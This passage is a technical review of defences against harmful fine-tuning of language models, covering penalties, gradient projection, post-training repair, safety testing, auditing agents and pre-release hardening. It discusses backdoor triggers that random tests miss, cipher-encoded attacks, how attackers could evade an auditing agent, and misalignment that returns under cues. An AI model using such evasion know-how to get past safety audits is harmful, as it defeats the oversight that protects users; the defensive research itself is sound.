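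Soligo and others found in 2026 that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned in one field only. A penalty on weight distance might therefore favour broad misalignment, the worse outcome, while a KL penalty favours the narrower kind. They also found that misalignment suppressed by a KL penalty appeared after a little more training without the penalty. A provider could apply the penalty in every later fine-tuning job, but nobody can enforce it on released weights.

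The general questions may also have missed some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that seemed well behaved after inoculation prompting or further training on harmless data. They misbehaved again when the test questions contained cues from the bad training data.

### Projecting updates away from safety

A distance penalty treats all directions of change alike, while projection methods try to block only the directions that matter for safety. Projection methods differ in how they find these directions.

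SafeGrad looks for conflicts between gradients. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method filters out the parts of the task gradient that work against safety. In the simplest version of this idea, the program computes a task gradient g and a gradient s of the loss on safety examples. If g · s is negative, a step that helps the task would raise the safety loss, so the program replaces g with

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

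For example, if g is (3, 1) and s is (−1, 1), then g · s is −2 and the corrected gradient g′ is (2, 2). The dot product of g′ and s is zero, so a sufficiently small step along g′ leaves the safety loss almost unchanged.

SaLoRA uses the model's activations instead. It projects the LoRA update into a null space, which is a set of changes that have no effect on chosen activations. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span a layer's typical inputs on safety prompts, a basic null-space projection replaces the update ΔW with

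$$\Delta W\,(I-UU^{\top}).$$

The layer's output then stays exactly the same for any input within the span of U. This small guarantee holds for all training data, but it covers only prompts whose activations lie within that span. A harmful request in an unusual form might produce activations outside it.

Safe LoRA and AsFT take their direction from the difference between the safety-trained model and its base model, $d=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}}$. Safe LoRA projects the update onto this direction after fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, instead penalise the rest of the update during training:

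$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2,\qquad C=d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top}.$$

C gives the part of the update along d, and I − C gives the part perpendicular to d. Yang and colleagues chose this penalty after finding that models stayed safe when moved far along d but became unsafe after a short distance in harmful directions, which were almost perpendicular to d.

Tests of the method used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 news classification examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. The table gives averages.

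| | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.5% | 83.3% |
| Lisa | 14.5% | 79.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.8% | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 4.1% | 83.8% |

AsFT did best on both measures, but its explanation is doubtful. The cosine of the angle between d and an update averaged 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, so both kinds are nearly perpendicular to d. The squared cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along d, which is about 0.007% for a random update. If d is treated as a single direction, the penalty therefore falls on almost all of any update, harmful or not. AsFT would then be close to an ordinary penalty on weight distance, and its good results would not show that it had found the directions that matter for safety.

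Another option is to freeze the weights most relevant to safety. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average attack success rate of 53.8% over one direct and three disguised attacks. Freezing the top 10% of weights lowered this to 34.0%, and freezing the top 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Safety seems to be spread over so many weights that fine-tuning can still damage it by changing the unfrozen ones.

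WSR-Tune, proposed in the same paper, changes the coordinates of the weights before freezing any of them. It records the inputs to each layer on safety examples, finds the main directions in which those inputs vary, and rewrites the layer's weights in terms of these directions. It then freezes the 10% of the new coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive. In the same test, the attack success rate was 14.7%, lower than the rate after freezing half of the original weights.

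### Do safe directions stay safe?

Most of these methods identify the important directions before fine-tuning and assume they will still be the right ones later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) argues that this assumption fails, and also tries to explain why harmless data can weaken safety.

They measure damage as the fall, Δu, in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. For a small change in weights Δθ,

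$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's predictions on safety prompts change as its weights move in each direction. If F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of length 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second.

If only a few directions are sensitive, a random update in a model with billions of weights will almost entirely miss them. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety. Springer and colleagues explain this with three conditions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

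1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a small number of directions.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component, at most a small number ε, in those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

Let g be the initial gradient, and ∇g the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the weights. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the change in the weights is

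$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3),$$

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. By the second condition, the first term hardly touches the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term does. After weighting by sensitivity, the movement in those directions is at least about γt²/2. Damage grows with the square of movement, so the leading term of the lower bound is

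$$\Delta u\gtrsim\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

The bound grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time makes it sixteen times larger. A model could therefore seem stable at first and then lose its safety quickly, without any sudden change in the training process. The result applies only to early training, while the approximations hold.

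The proof has a gap at the last step. The formula for damage is an approximation with an error of order t³, and for small t a term in t³ outweighs one in t⁴. If both had a coefficient of 1, the bound at t = 0.1 would be 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and therefore uninformative. The gap can probably be repaired in the ideal case where ε is zero, because the cubic error then vanishes. As written, though, the proof does not establish fourth-power growth from the start of training.

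The theory also makes idealised assumptions. It assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal answers to safety prompts, although an appendix weakens this requirement. It also assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly, whereas real training takes separate steps on small batches and usually rescales the gradient. The third condition is an assumption about the task and the model, and the theorem does not establish how often it holds.

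Springer and colleagues conclude that projection defences offer only temporary protection, but their theorem describes training without a projection. If a defence removes the component of every update along a fixed set of directions, the model never moves in those directions, however much the gradient changes direction. The defence could still fail if the sensitive directions changed as the model moved. Springer and colleagues discuss this rotation and bound how fast it can happen, but they do not prove that it defeats a defence that projects every update.

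The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. A judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the Llama model.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
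| School mathematics | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Random ordinary instructions | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Ordinary instructions selected to weaken safety | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They also calculated an overlap score from the Fisher matrix and the change in each model's weights. When training adjusted all the weights, the score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the safer ones, though it did not separate out the selected ordinary instructions. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

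This gives some support to the idea that movement in sensitive directions damages safety. But the score is computed from the weights of the tuned model, so it does not predict damage before training. The experiments did not measure the strength of the curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computing power, or record whether damage grew with the fourth power of time. Two of the LoRA runs on harmless data did not change the Llama model's harmfulness, although the paper describes the damage as unavoidable.

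The evidence for the first condition is also less direct than it looks. The estimated Fisher matrix had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as the theory requires, but the estimate came from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero for any model.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that fixed directions can remain useful throughout an ordinary fine-tuning job. WSR-Tune chooses its coordinates before fine-tuning and does not update them. After three epochs of school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average attack success rate of 6.9% with this protection and 20.8% without it. However, the training data was not chosen to turn the gradient towards the unprotected directions, and a customer who wanted to remove the safety training could choose data for that purpose. Springer and colleagues recommend methods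 that take curvature into account. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) applies this approach to repairing a model after fine-tuning.

### Tight limits and the customer's task

A tighter limit usually protects safety better but leaves less room for learning. A small example shows why. Suppose a training example has two possible answers, the customer wants the one with original probability q, and c is its probability after training. With a KL penalty of strength λ, training minimises

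$$-\ln c+\lambda\left[c\ln\frac{c}{q}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-q}\right].$$

The next table gives the value of c at the minimum for two starting probabilities.

| Strength λ | Answer that starts at 1% | Answer that starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 28% | 66% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 36% |

This calculation does not measure harm. The penalty discourages compliance with a harmful request only because the original model assigned that response a low probability, and it discourages a useful answer with the same probability just as much. Customers often pay for fine-tuning because they want answers that the original model would rarely give. An attacker would do best with harmful requests that the original model already answers some of the time.

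How much a defence lowers accuracy depends on the task and the model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned four models on mathematics with several defences. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, then the task accuracy.

| | No defence | Lisa | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 10.0% / 14.4% | 5.3% / 19.7% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 3.5% / 11.3% | 3.4% / 5.7% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
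| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 4.2% / 70.9% | 3.7% / 71.6% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% / 69.8% | 3.0% / 65.3% | 4.8% / 36.6% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

AsFT did not reduce accuracy on news classification in its designers' tests, but in Kim and colleagues' tests it roughly halved the accuracy of three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen, it improved accuracy but not safety. WSR-Tune had the best overall balance of safety and accuracy, though Kim and colleagues designed it and chose the settings for all the methods. A provider who tuned λ on one model or task could easily have the wrong value for the next.

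Adaptive regularisation adjusts λ during training instead of using one fixed value for every customer. A safety critic, such as a separate judge model, rates the risk, and the program raises λ when the risk looks high and lowers it when the risk looks low. A customer with an unusual but harmless task could then train under a light penalty, while stray harmful examples would trigger a heavy one.

This makes the defence depend on recognising harm, as a filter does. The critic may fail to detect the harm in harmless-looking data that get past filters, and an attacker who finds such data can train with λ close to its minimum. The provider could raise that minimum, but this would reduce accuracy for every customer.

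## Repairing and checking the model after fine-tuning

A provider can also let the customer's job run without restrictions and repair the finished model. The same repair can be used whatever the data and training settings, but it has to undo the damage without removing the improvements the customer paid for. The provider then needs to check the repaired model, and will miss any damage that doesn't show up during the check.

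### Deleting harmful weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete the weights that seem to matter most for harmful answers. They run a set D of harmful questions and answers through the tuned model and give each weight the score

$$h_j=|w_j|\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}\lVert X_j\rVert,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the size of the input that it multiplies. A weight of −0.5 with an average input size of 2 scores 1, and a weight of 0.1 with the same input scores 0.2. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This took about two minutes, compared with 47 minutes for the fine-tuning.

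The main tests used nearly the same set-up as the tests of Lisa, the method that combines safety examples with a distance penalty. A Llama 2 model again learned to classify sentiment, but 20% of the examples were harmful instead of 10%.

| Share of weights deleted | None | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 79.4% | 73.6% | 68.7% | 64.6% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| Task accuracy | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 80.1% |

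After fine-tuning on clean data alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 52.3% of the prompts. Deleting 10% of the weights therefore undid about half the harm that the harmful examples had added. When all the data were clean, Antidote did not improve safety (52.9%).

Antidote's main advantage is that aggressive training weakens it less. When the learning rate for fine-tuning on school mathematics was increased a hundredfold, the share of unsafe answers rose from 64.4% to 77.3% with Lisa, but only from 65.6% to 68.8% with Antidote.

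Antidote assumes that harmful answers depend on particular weights, but the researchers' own tests give this little support. When they scored the weights using harmless data, the average share of unsafe answers was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% using harmful data. In another test, they ranked the weights by size alone, and the share was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% using 1,000 harmful examples. Without a defence, it was about 79%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting large weights of any kind. Kim and colleagues' experiments with frozen weights also suggested that safety is spread widely through the model.

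### Adding back a safety direction

Task arithmetic does not need to find the harmful weights. The provider takes a reference model, gives a copy of it extra safety training, and treats the difference between the two as a safety direction. The repair adds some of that difference to the tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{reference}})$$

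If the extra safety training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.30 and that weight is 0.15 in the tuned model, a repair with α = 0.2 changes it to 0.19.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this repair with two slower alternatives. One fine-tunes the original model again, using methods such as SafeGrad to protect safety during training. The other, called unlearning, trains the fine-tuned model not to give harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over seven benchmarks. All the fine-tuning data were harmless.

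| | Original | Tuned | Task arithmetic | Repeated fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds, while the alternatives can take hours. It did best on models with little damage and worst on those with severe damage. Many of the repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original model did. They may also refuse more harmless requests, but these averages don't cover those. Each figure comes from a single run.

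The result of a repair depends heavily on its strength, α. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair with α = 0.2 raised the rate to 72.0% and left accuracy on a medical exam almost unchanged (50.0%, compared with 50.6% before the repair). At full strength, the same method reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A provider who applied one fixed strength to every customer's model could do more damage than the fine-tuning did.

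### Correcting the change in weights

Other methods start from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight and decide how much of it to keep. *Safe Delta*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), estimates what the changes contribute to the customer's task and what they cost in safety. In simplified form, if $u_j$ is the usefulness of change j and $s_j$ its safety cost, the method looks for the set K of changes that solves

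$$\max_{K}\ \sum_{j\in K}u_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j\in K}s_j\le B,$$

where B is the largest acceptable total cost. Suppose three changes have a usefulness of 5, 4 and 3 and safety costs of 4, 1 and 1. With B = 2, the best choice is to drop the first change, although it is the most useful, and keep the other two. Safe Delta then adds a correction for the safety loss that remains. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar method, IRR, which removes the changes it identifies as unsafe and recalibrates the rest.

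Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the model's gains from harmless data. The limit B applies only to the estimated loss of safety, so it is not a guarantee. The real loss can exceed B if the estimates miss a kind of harm, or if two changes are harmless separately but harmful together.

### Retraining on a few examples

The smallest repair, from *Safety at One Shot*, briefly retrains the tuned model on a single safety example. Probes can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones inside a model that has stopped refusing, so the repair may only have to reconnect that information to refusal, which could explain why one example is enough.

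*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested one-example repair on models tuned for 12 ordinary tasks. On Llama-3-8B, the repair reduced the average share of harmful answers on one benchmark from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions stayed at 87.2%, while accuracy on science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%. On Qwen2-7B, harmful answers fell from 19.2% to 4.9% and accuracy from 73.0% to 66.6%. The paper promotes a rival method, and more careful tuning of the repair might have avoided some of these losses.

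In November 2026, Latif and colleagues repaired a model that had become less safe through training in reasoning. VibeThinker-3B is a small open model, derived from Qwen2.5-3B, that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Their method, ESPG, works without gradients. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and has another AI model score the copies' answers. Safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones score highly. The weights then move towards the noise that scored best:

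$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the score-weighted average of the noise, and α is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$, their values before the repair, with strength λ.

With only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful, the repair reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. Qwen2.5-3B had a rate of 10.5% in the same test. The repaired model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, one fewer than before. Without the pull towards the original weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results come from one training run, and the same AI model judged responses in both training and the test. Latif and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests.

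### Recovery without changing the weights

HyperSafe, published in July 2026, adds a small side network to the fine-tuned model without changing its weights. The side network has 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model. It reads the model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers.

Training a new side network for every customer would be slow, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. The provider runs 50 prompts from the customer's task through the tuned model and averages the activations at each layer. The hypernetwork turns these averages into a side network in less than a minute. Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on models tuned for 18 tasks and tested it on models tuned for four others, then repeated the experiment with two other sets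 of held-out tasks.

Across three benchmarks and two model families, the average share of harmful answers fell from 19–31% to at most 0.1%. Average task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, although the Llama model lost 3.5 points on news classification. These are the best results of any repair described here, but Aliev and colleagues tested only models tuned on harmless data and did not try to defeat the method. Their harmless test prompts were mostly ordinary exam questions and instructions, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the repaired models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

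HyperSafe classifies prompts, so an adaptive attacker can look for harmful prompts that it scores as safe. The attacker also supplies the data that shape the model's activations, and the hypernetwork builds the side network from those activations. Nobody has yet shown whether an attacker could use this to produce a side network that fails.

### What a clean test establishes

After a repair, the provider would normally ask the model some harmful questions and count the failures. Suppose it passes 300 tests out of 300. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For p = 1%, that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean result therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of

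$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. A model that fails on 1% of harmful requests would give 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge misses one harmful answer in ten, the limit for 300 tests rises from about 1.0% to 1.1%. The calculation also assumes that the provider did not use the test prompts to choose the repair. If a provider tries 20 repairs that each leave a failure rate of 1%, and the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one repair passes all 300 tests.

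More seriously, the bound covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Published benchmarks are not random samples of what users will ask, and they often disagree. One of Seth and colleagues' models, tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. Changes of wording can matter even more. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of a set of harmful requests as originally worded, and with 91.5% when rewritten in the most effective of 20 styles.

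General benchmarks can also miss damage in the customer's own field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general benchmarks fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests for unfair lending decisions, its refusal rate fell from only 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, in which case the number of refusals fell from two to none.

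Random testing is weakest against behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. Suppose a model has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. A set of 300 random prompts has a 0.03% chance of including the trigger, and the provider would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. The 1% bound is still correct, because the model fails on far fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. But the attacker knows the trigger and can put it in every request. If the provider uses a fixed list of prompts that lacks the trigger, repeating the test will not find the backdoor.

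### Auditing the whole job

The training data may contain clues to the trigger, so a provider can use the data to decide what to test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini automated this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025). Their auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training examples, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt the benchmark to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a possible trigger or encoding the requests in a cipher found in the data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

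The auditor was tested on eight models tuned with published attacks and five tuned on harmless data, with 20 audits per model. The attacks had all got past OpenAI's existing checks. The table gives the share of attack audits that the auditor flagged with the threshold set to allow a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% |
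| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% |

The adapted benchmark made the largest difference, which suggests that a standard test misses much of the damage. With all its tools, the auditor detected every attack at least some of the time, including two that used ciphers. An audit with only the data and the two models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

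The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. The detection rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate allowed. With every tool except the ability to run code, the auditor flagged 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at a 5% rate, so a few high scores for harmless fine-tuning jobs can change the detection rate greatly. Some of these jobs scored high because the fine-tuning had in fact weakened the model's refusals.

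False alarms would also outnumber real attacks if attacks were rare. Suppose a provider audits 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are attacks. At the measured rates, the auditor flags 56 attacks and 999 harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in 19 is an attack. A human reviewer could examine the flagged jobs, but the other 44 attacks would go through.

An adaptive attacker would evade detection more often than the average suggests, because they can choose the kind of attack the auditor detects least often. In these tests, that attack passed bad behaviour from one model to another through lists of numbers. The attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 56.2% chance of detection, there is an 82% chance that at least one of three attempts goes undetected, unless the provider closes the account after the first alarm. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the auditor with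 misleading training examples, but they expect a more skilled attacker might manage it.

### Who would repair a model

The provider of a fine-tuning service can use all of these methods, and has a reason to, since the harmful answers would come from its own servers. A customer cannot remove the repair directly, but if the service allows further fine-tuning of a tuned model, the next job may undo it. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs last through repeated rounds of fine-tuning, so the provider would have to repair and check the model after every job.

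A company that fine-tunes released weights for its own use can also repair its model, if it has what the method requires. Task arithmetic requires two compatible reference models, and HyperSafe requires a hypernetwork trained for the same model family. The company has good reason to repair accidental damage, though perhaps not if the repair makes the model much less accurate.

Someone who fine-tunes released weights to remove refusals will not repair the model, because they want the refusals gone. Publishing a repaired version would not stop them, because they can fine-tune it again or run the model without the side network.

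## Hardening the model before release

Anyone who downloads released weights can fine-tune them without any filter, penalty or repair, so the developer has to harden the model against harmful fine-tuning before publishing it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts only once, while the attacker sees the released weights and then controls every update, including how many to make.

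Hardening can also protect a fine-tuning service. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that it doesn't require access to the customer's data, and that the developer does it once instead of after every job. But the developer doesn't know what data an attacker will use or how long they will train. Each hardening method therefore trains the model against an approximation of the attack, and the protection may not extend to attacks that differ from it.

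### Two strategies and four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen methods. A successful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can target either property. Twelve of the methods mainly use anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn them but is designed to ruin its general abilities in the process.

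The survey also sorts the methods by the loss the developer minimises. In the table, $L_h$ is the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers, $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals plus $L_c$.

| Template | Loss | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
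| Removal of harmful information | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$, where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

These templates are simplifications, and some methods fit more than one. AntiDote, which is unrelated to the repair method Antidote, trains the model against harmful LoRA adapters that another network generates, so it could also count as a simulated attack. KT-IPA combines two templates. LoX requires no further training and instead strengthens the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced.

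### How a flat stretch delays an attack

Many anchoring methods try to weaken the gradient an attacker would follow. A one-dimensional loss curve shows what this can achieve. Let x be the distance the weights have moved towards harmful behaviour. In an unprotected model, the harmful loss starts at 4 and falls with slope −1, and the model complies reliably once the loss reaches 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each gradient step moves x by 0.01, so the attack takes 300 steps.

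Suppose that hardening reduces the slope to −0.05 for the first unit of distance and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. Each step on the flat stretch moves x by only 0.0005, so crossing it takes 2,000 steps. By then the loss has fallen only to 3.95, but another 295 steps bring it down to 1. A tester who stopped after 500 steps would see a loss of 3.99 and might conclude that the model could not learn harmful answers.

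The delay also depends on the attacker's choices. A learning rate ten times as high would cut the total from 2,295 steps to about 230. Many training programs also rescale the gradient, so small slopes slow the attack less. If the program made every step 0.01 long regardless of the slope, the attack would take 395 steps, only 95 more than on the unprotected model.

Zloczower and colleagues draw a similar curve but describe it as one possible mechanism, which nobody has established for every anchoring method. Their tests fit the general pattern, since all 72 of their longer attacks on hardened models left the model more harmful than it was at release.

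### Vaccine: refusing under bounded perturbations

The group that designed Lisa also proposed Vaccine, in 2024. Harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations that a model produces when it reads the original safety examples. Vaccine tries to teach refusals that survive such shifts. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run a batch of safety examples through the model and compute g, the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations.
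2. Shift the activations in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by $\varepsilon=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Run the batch again with the shift in place, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

The shift always has length ρ. For example, if g is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ρ = 2, the shift is (1.2, 1.6).

The defence assumes that an attack will shift the activations by no more than ρ, but longer or more aggressive fine-tuning can shift them further. The developer could raise ρ, but a model that had to answer correctly under very large shifts would probably lose the ability to tell requests apart. Even within the limit, the defence gives no guarantee, because each round of hardening tests only one estimate of the worst shift.

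*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) applies the shifts only to selected layers. Its default test used 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, which is a milder attack than training on harmful examples alone.

Vaccine has done poorly in comparisons by other groups. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20% harmful data. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.9% of harmful prompts with Vaccine and to 33.6% with ordinary safety training. The paper promotes a rival method, and its settings may not have suited Vaccine.

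In *OASIS*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest that such results arise because the perturbations in existing methods often conflict with the harmful gradients and can end up helping the model learn harmful features. OASIS makes the perturbations perpendicular to the harmful gradients, much as SafeGrad corrects the task gradient, and concentrates training on the layers that matter most for safety. They report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing methods, on four models and three ordinary tasks. They designed OASIS for fine-tuning services, so the result does not cover an attacker who also controls the training method.

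### RepNoise: removing harmful information

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. The developer trains the model on three goals at once: keep refusals and ordinary abilities intact, raise the loss on harmful answers, and make the activations on harmful answers look like random noise. For the last goal, it uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

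$$R_{\text{purge}}=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(n,n')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,n)].$$

Here a and a′ are activations on harmful answers, n and n′ are samples of random noise, and k is a score that is higher for vectors closer together. The measure is positive if the activations resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, and zero when the activations and the noise have the same distribution.

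This defence relies on the attacker needing the features that the developer found and removed. It doesn't cover kinds of harm missing from the developer's data, or an attacker with enough data to rebuild the features. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used an example with a single weight to show that a model can contain no information about an answer and still learn it in one step.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) found in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that a RepNoise model's gradients seemed to point in random directions across different batches of harmful data. They believe that the gradients still add up to a usable training direction over many batches. In a simplified case, each batch contributes a useful push of 0.1 and independent noise of size 1. After 100 batches, the pushes add up to 10 and the noise typically to about 10. After 2,500 batches, the pushes add up to 250 and the noise to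 about 50. Noise of this kind therefore protects much better against short attacks than against long ones.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that RepNoise gave little protection against fine-tuning attacks. Across five attacks, a RepNoise model had an average attack success rate of 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama 2 and the other a version of Llama 3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence.

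### Booster and Antibody: simulating one step

*Booster* (2024) attributes the loss of safety to the "harmful perturbation", meaning the change that a step on harmful data makes to the weights. During safety training, the developer simulates one such step and penalises the progress it makes:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_h(\theta)-L_h\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

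The bracketed term is how much the harmful loss falls after a step of length ρ. For small ρ, this is about ρ times the length of the gradient. With ρ = 0.1, if training shortens the gradient from 2 to 0.5, the fall shrinks from about 0.2 to about 0.05. By penalising this fall, Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights.

This assumes that an attacker's progress in one short step predicts their progress over a whole attack. The penalty constrains the loss only within a distance ρ of the release point, and the slope may be as steep as before beyond that distance.

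Antibody uses a very similar penalty but adjusts its strength during training, adding only as much as needed to keep flattening the harmful loss. It also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated step. Nguyen and colleagues say they aim to increase the number of training steps needed to make the model harmful, so they claim only to delay harm, not to prevent it.

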